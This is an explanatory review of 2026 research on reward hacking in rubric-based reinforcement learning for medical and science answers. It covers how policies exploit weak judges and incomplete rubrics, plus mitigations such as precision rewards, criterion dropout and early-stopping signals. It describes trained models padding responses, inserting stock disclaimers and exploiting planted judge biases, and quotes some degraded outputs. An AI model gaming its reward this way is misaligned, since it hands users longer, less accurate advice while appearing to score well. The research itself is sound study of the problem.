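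Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses may fit a patient's symptoms, the model named an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single attempt by the ordinary RLCR model. On programming problems, its first answer was right more often, at 48% compared with 27%. The reward counts correct answers regardless of order, which may explain the weaker first diagnosis. A designer who wants the most likely answer first would also have to reward the order.

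## Rubric rewards in medicine and science: responses that score well and get worse

Calibration rewards only work when there is a known answer to compare each response with, and many questions have no single right answer. For example, there are many good ways to explain how to treat a minor burn at home. Rubric-based reinforcement learning can train models on such questions by having a model judge mark each response against written criteria.

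In May 2026, a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The paper reports two ways rubric rewards can go wrong. In the first, called verifier failure, the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet. In the second, the rubric leaves out something that matters, so even a judge that applies it correctly will reward worse responses.

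### The reward and the judges

Each question has its own rubric, which can include undesirable criteria with negative weights. The reward is

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights,

where every weight counts as positive. Here is an invented rubric for the question about the burn:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water and explains why | 5 |
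| Lists at least three signs that a burn needs medical attention | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the burn gets worse | 2 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −2 |

Suppose a response explains why to cool the burn, lists two warning signs, advises seeing a doctor if it gets worse, and doesn't mention butter. It earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 of the 12 points, a reward of 0.75.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, OpenAI's older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The team used a panel of three more capable judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation, never for training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority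 on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in each subject.

The panel can also be wrong. The team compared all five models with human experts on a separate set of responses, using a score out of 100 that averages performance on the criteria the experts passed and those they failed. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80 in both. The panel is therefore a better judge than the weak verifier but not clearly better than the strong one.

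### When the verifier is wrong

A rising reward can reflect better responses, more verifier errors or both. To separate them, the Scale AI team looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier credits at one checkpoint but did not credit 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

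If the verifier newly credits the burn criteria with weights of 5 and 3, and all three judges reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. If even one judge accepts it, the rate is 0.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The high rates at the first checkpoint probably reflect ordinary marking errors, so the rise in these rates is better evidence of exploitation than their level. But some of the rise could have happened without the policy learning any exploits, because the verifier's random errors make up a larger share of new credit as real improvements run out.

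The reward curves are further evidence of exploitation. With the weak verifier in medicine, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in repeat runs with 14B and 32B policies, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The team also tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

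| Training verifier | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4% | 29.3% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Strong | 21.4% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

The model trained with the weak verifier lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, though it still finished well above its starting point. The one trained with the strong verifier kept almost all of its gain.

Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They fall into three types, illustrated here with the burn rubric:

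- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The response says to cool the burn but doesn't explain why, and the verifier credits the whole criterion.
- **Reading in something unstated (34.6%).** The response says to keep an eye on the burn, and the verifier infers the advice to see a doctor.
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%).** The response lists three symptoms that any burn causes, and the verifier accepts them as signs that a burn needs medical attention.

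The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Language models described and sorted the errors, so the exact shares may not be reliable.

#### Planting a bias on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time by adding a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

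reward = rubric score + 0.5 × planted feature.

The feature is 1 if the response, for example, praises itself, uses certain words or includes a blessing, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if the feature was already common in good responses, perhaps because training had reinforced the feature and good responses together.

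Medical training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when the judge had no planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the judge added a 0.5 bonus for self-praise. This is direct evidence that a bias in the judge can turn an improvement into a decline, although the bonus is probably larger than most biases in real judges.

#### Knowing when to stop

Using three frontier models to check every checkpoint is expensive. The Scale AI team found a cheaper warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write responses and measured how probable it found them with and without the rubric:

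gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric.

The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

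### When the rubric is wrong

A better verifier corrects only the first problem. The team took the final medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its responses with those of the original model on 500 questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. When the same three frontier models judged the responses without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7:

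| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges without the rubric also preferred the original model in the other three runs, though ratings fell less with a stronger verifier. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

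The team's explanation is that rubrics mostly reward a response for what it contains. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was on the presence of something, such as a fact, list, disclaimer or style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on the absence of something bad, such as a false statement. An average response could therefore fail every absence criterion and lose less than a tenth of its reward.

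Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with an answer. The burn rubric penalises recommending butter, but a response that recommends toothpaste, which is also a bad treatment for burns, would get full marks if it met every other criterion.

Adding a relevant-looking sentence can earn credit and rarely lowers the score. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can meet such criteria by adding a standard disclaimer, without reasoning about safety.

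#### What a machine-written rubric can look like

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) includes a complete RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. The response must include a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". It must also use each of two technical names for the condition at least twice. Two other criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the age range. A policy that trains on this rubric gets much more reward by padding its answer than by keeping it short.

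Better rubrics would probably help. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The models were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. The benchmark is weighted towards difficult pairs, including many where the worse response is longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs. Human authors also emphasise presence criteria, which carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, compared with 22.5% for absence criteria.

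### How far the correlations go

The Scale AI team also counted the factual claims in responses to 200 questions at eight checkpoints. When responses to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). But meeting more presence criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01), so these responses contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

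Longer responses may explain part of the fall in factual correctness, because the judges' instructions tie that rating to the number of errors. A response with one or two incorrect claims gets about a 5, and one with three or four gets about a 3. A response that doubles in length at the same error rate can therefore get a lower rating. Two pieces of wrong advice may well be worse for a patient than one, but the lower rating doesn't mean that each claim became less reliable.

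The correlations also don't establish the cause. Comparing responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, but length, presence scores and errors could all have risen during training for some other reason. The team acknowledges this and suggests testing the explanation by changing the rubrics. Researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University ran such experiments in October 2026.

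### A precision objective

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall, or coverage: how much of the desired content a response includes. They add a measure of precision, the share of the response that is worth including:

precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct ÷ all sentences

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage).

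To decide which sentences are necessary, the method divides one point of credit for each criterion equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat the advice to see a doctor, each gets a quarter of a point. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary, and separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

The first response to the burn question covers 7 of the 10 points for desirable content. Suppose four of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is then 0.4, and its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ 1.1 = 0.51. Removing five of the other six sentences raises precision to 0.8 and the reward to 0.75. A reward for coverage alone would be 0.70 for both versions.

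The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the RubricHub medical questions with this reward and with several alternatives. GPT-5.4 then evaluated the responses. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
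| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with more weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the original model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In its simplest version, the Scale AI explanation is that the rubrics put too little weight on what to avoid. If that were their only fault, the second and third alternatives, which added that weight, should have helped much more. One of the two general criteria required every part of the response to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. A likely reason they failed is that a response can only pass or fail each one. When every rollout for a question fails a criterion, that criterion has no effect on their advantages. Precision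 changes with every sentence, so it can distinguish a slightly padded response from a badly padded one.

The success of the precision reward supports the broader explanation that padding and errors spread because the reward did not penalise them. A version with slightly more emphasis on coverage covered as much as the coverage-only model (35.8%) and met 42.9% of the absence criteria, compared with 37.2% for the coverage-only model and 40.4% for the original.

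One test question is whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The coverage-only model gives a reasonable answer, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen" and starts again. It recommends the same three antihistamines four times before the response breaks off. In a physics example, the coverage-only model correctly calculates the work done by a force as 2π. It then adds a "verification" step in which it wrongly classifies the force as one that does no work around a closed path, explains away the contradiction and keeps 2π.

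#### How much depends on the judge's instructions

These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the Scale AI team's instructions, under which the judge should rate a short, accurate response above one that covers more but contains several errors. When they switched to another team's instructions, the precision reward's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. One variant, which used precision criteria written before training and produced responses of about 6,700 characters, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%.

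With some instructions, GPT-5.4 strongly prefers long responses that it would otherwise reject. The researchers did not report how the coverage-only model did under the second set of instructions. This also makes the Scale AI team's 78.4% less certain. Ratings from doctors or patients would be better evidence of whether the responses got worse.

The improvement over the original model is also smaller than you would expect from the win rate. GPT-5.4's average overall rating rose from 4.94 to 5.20 with the precision reward. Completeness and safety improved, factual correctness was about the same (4.81, down from 4.90), and conciseness was still lower than before training.

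### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric as it is but ignore a random part of it at each training step. All responses to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", from earning credit every time.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to evaluate it on different questions. The table shows Claude's scores with no dropout and with about half the criteria dropped. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

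| Test | Best score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the model lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with dropout, and 21.5 without it. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have helped much more than dropout did, but finding that checkpoint requires a good judge or a warning sign such as the policy's own probabilities.

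It is unclear why dropout helps. Dropping half the criteria at random halves the average credit for every criterion over many steps, so a trick still earns as much relative to honest work as it did before. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that dropout makes the training signal noisier for responses that depend on a single criterion, which slows the learning of such tricks.

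Rubrics with repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to one in two. In six comparisons across three model sizes and both subjects, block dropout added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to Claude's late scores. Most of the results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

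These experiments address how the policy exploits its verifier. Claude also marked responses against rubrics, so we can't tell from its scores whether dropout reduces the padding and errors that a rubric fails to penalise. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric itself before training starts.

### What rubrics still add

A program can replace a judge for criteria with a definite value, such as a time or a position. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such checks in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, on questions about images. A language model first extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, so it can't supply the correct value when the response omits it. Additional criteria count only if the response satisfies the essential ones, just as some length rewards count only if the answer is correct.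 Across 15 benchmarks, the trained model averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than one trained on answer checks alone, depending on the training data. The best version scored 4.7 points higher than the original model.

For open-ended medical questions, rubric rewards do bring improvements compared with no reward at all. With the strong verifier, the Scale AI team's model gained about ten points on HealthBench. That gain partly reflects HealthBench's own emphasis on whether content is present, since judges without the rubric rated the trained model's responses 0.84 points higher for completeness but 0.24 points lower overall. There is clearer evidence of a benefit from the precision reward, which raised coverage on HealthBench from 13.4% to 25.2%. GPT-5.4 also preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 74.1% of the time.

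The reward for overall preference produced almost as high a win rate as the precision reward on the RubricHub medical questions, but its responses covered 27.5% of the desired content, compared with 32.5% for the precision reward. A judge's general impression seems to be enough to prevent padding, but detailed criteria help the model include more of what an expert would look for.

The original model already knew much of this content. When the Scale AI team put the medical rubric in its prompt, the panel gave its answers a reward of 0.75, about twice the best that the model trained with the weak verifier reached without seeing the rubric. Anyone who has a rubric for a question will therefore get a more complete answer by showing it to the model than by training the model on other rubrics. Training is useful for questions that have no rubric, where the model has to work out what a good answer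 should include.
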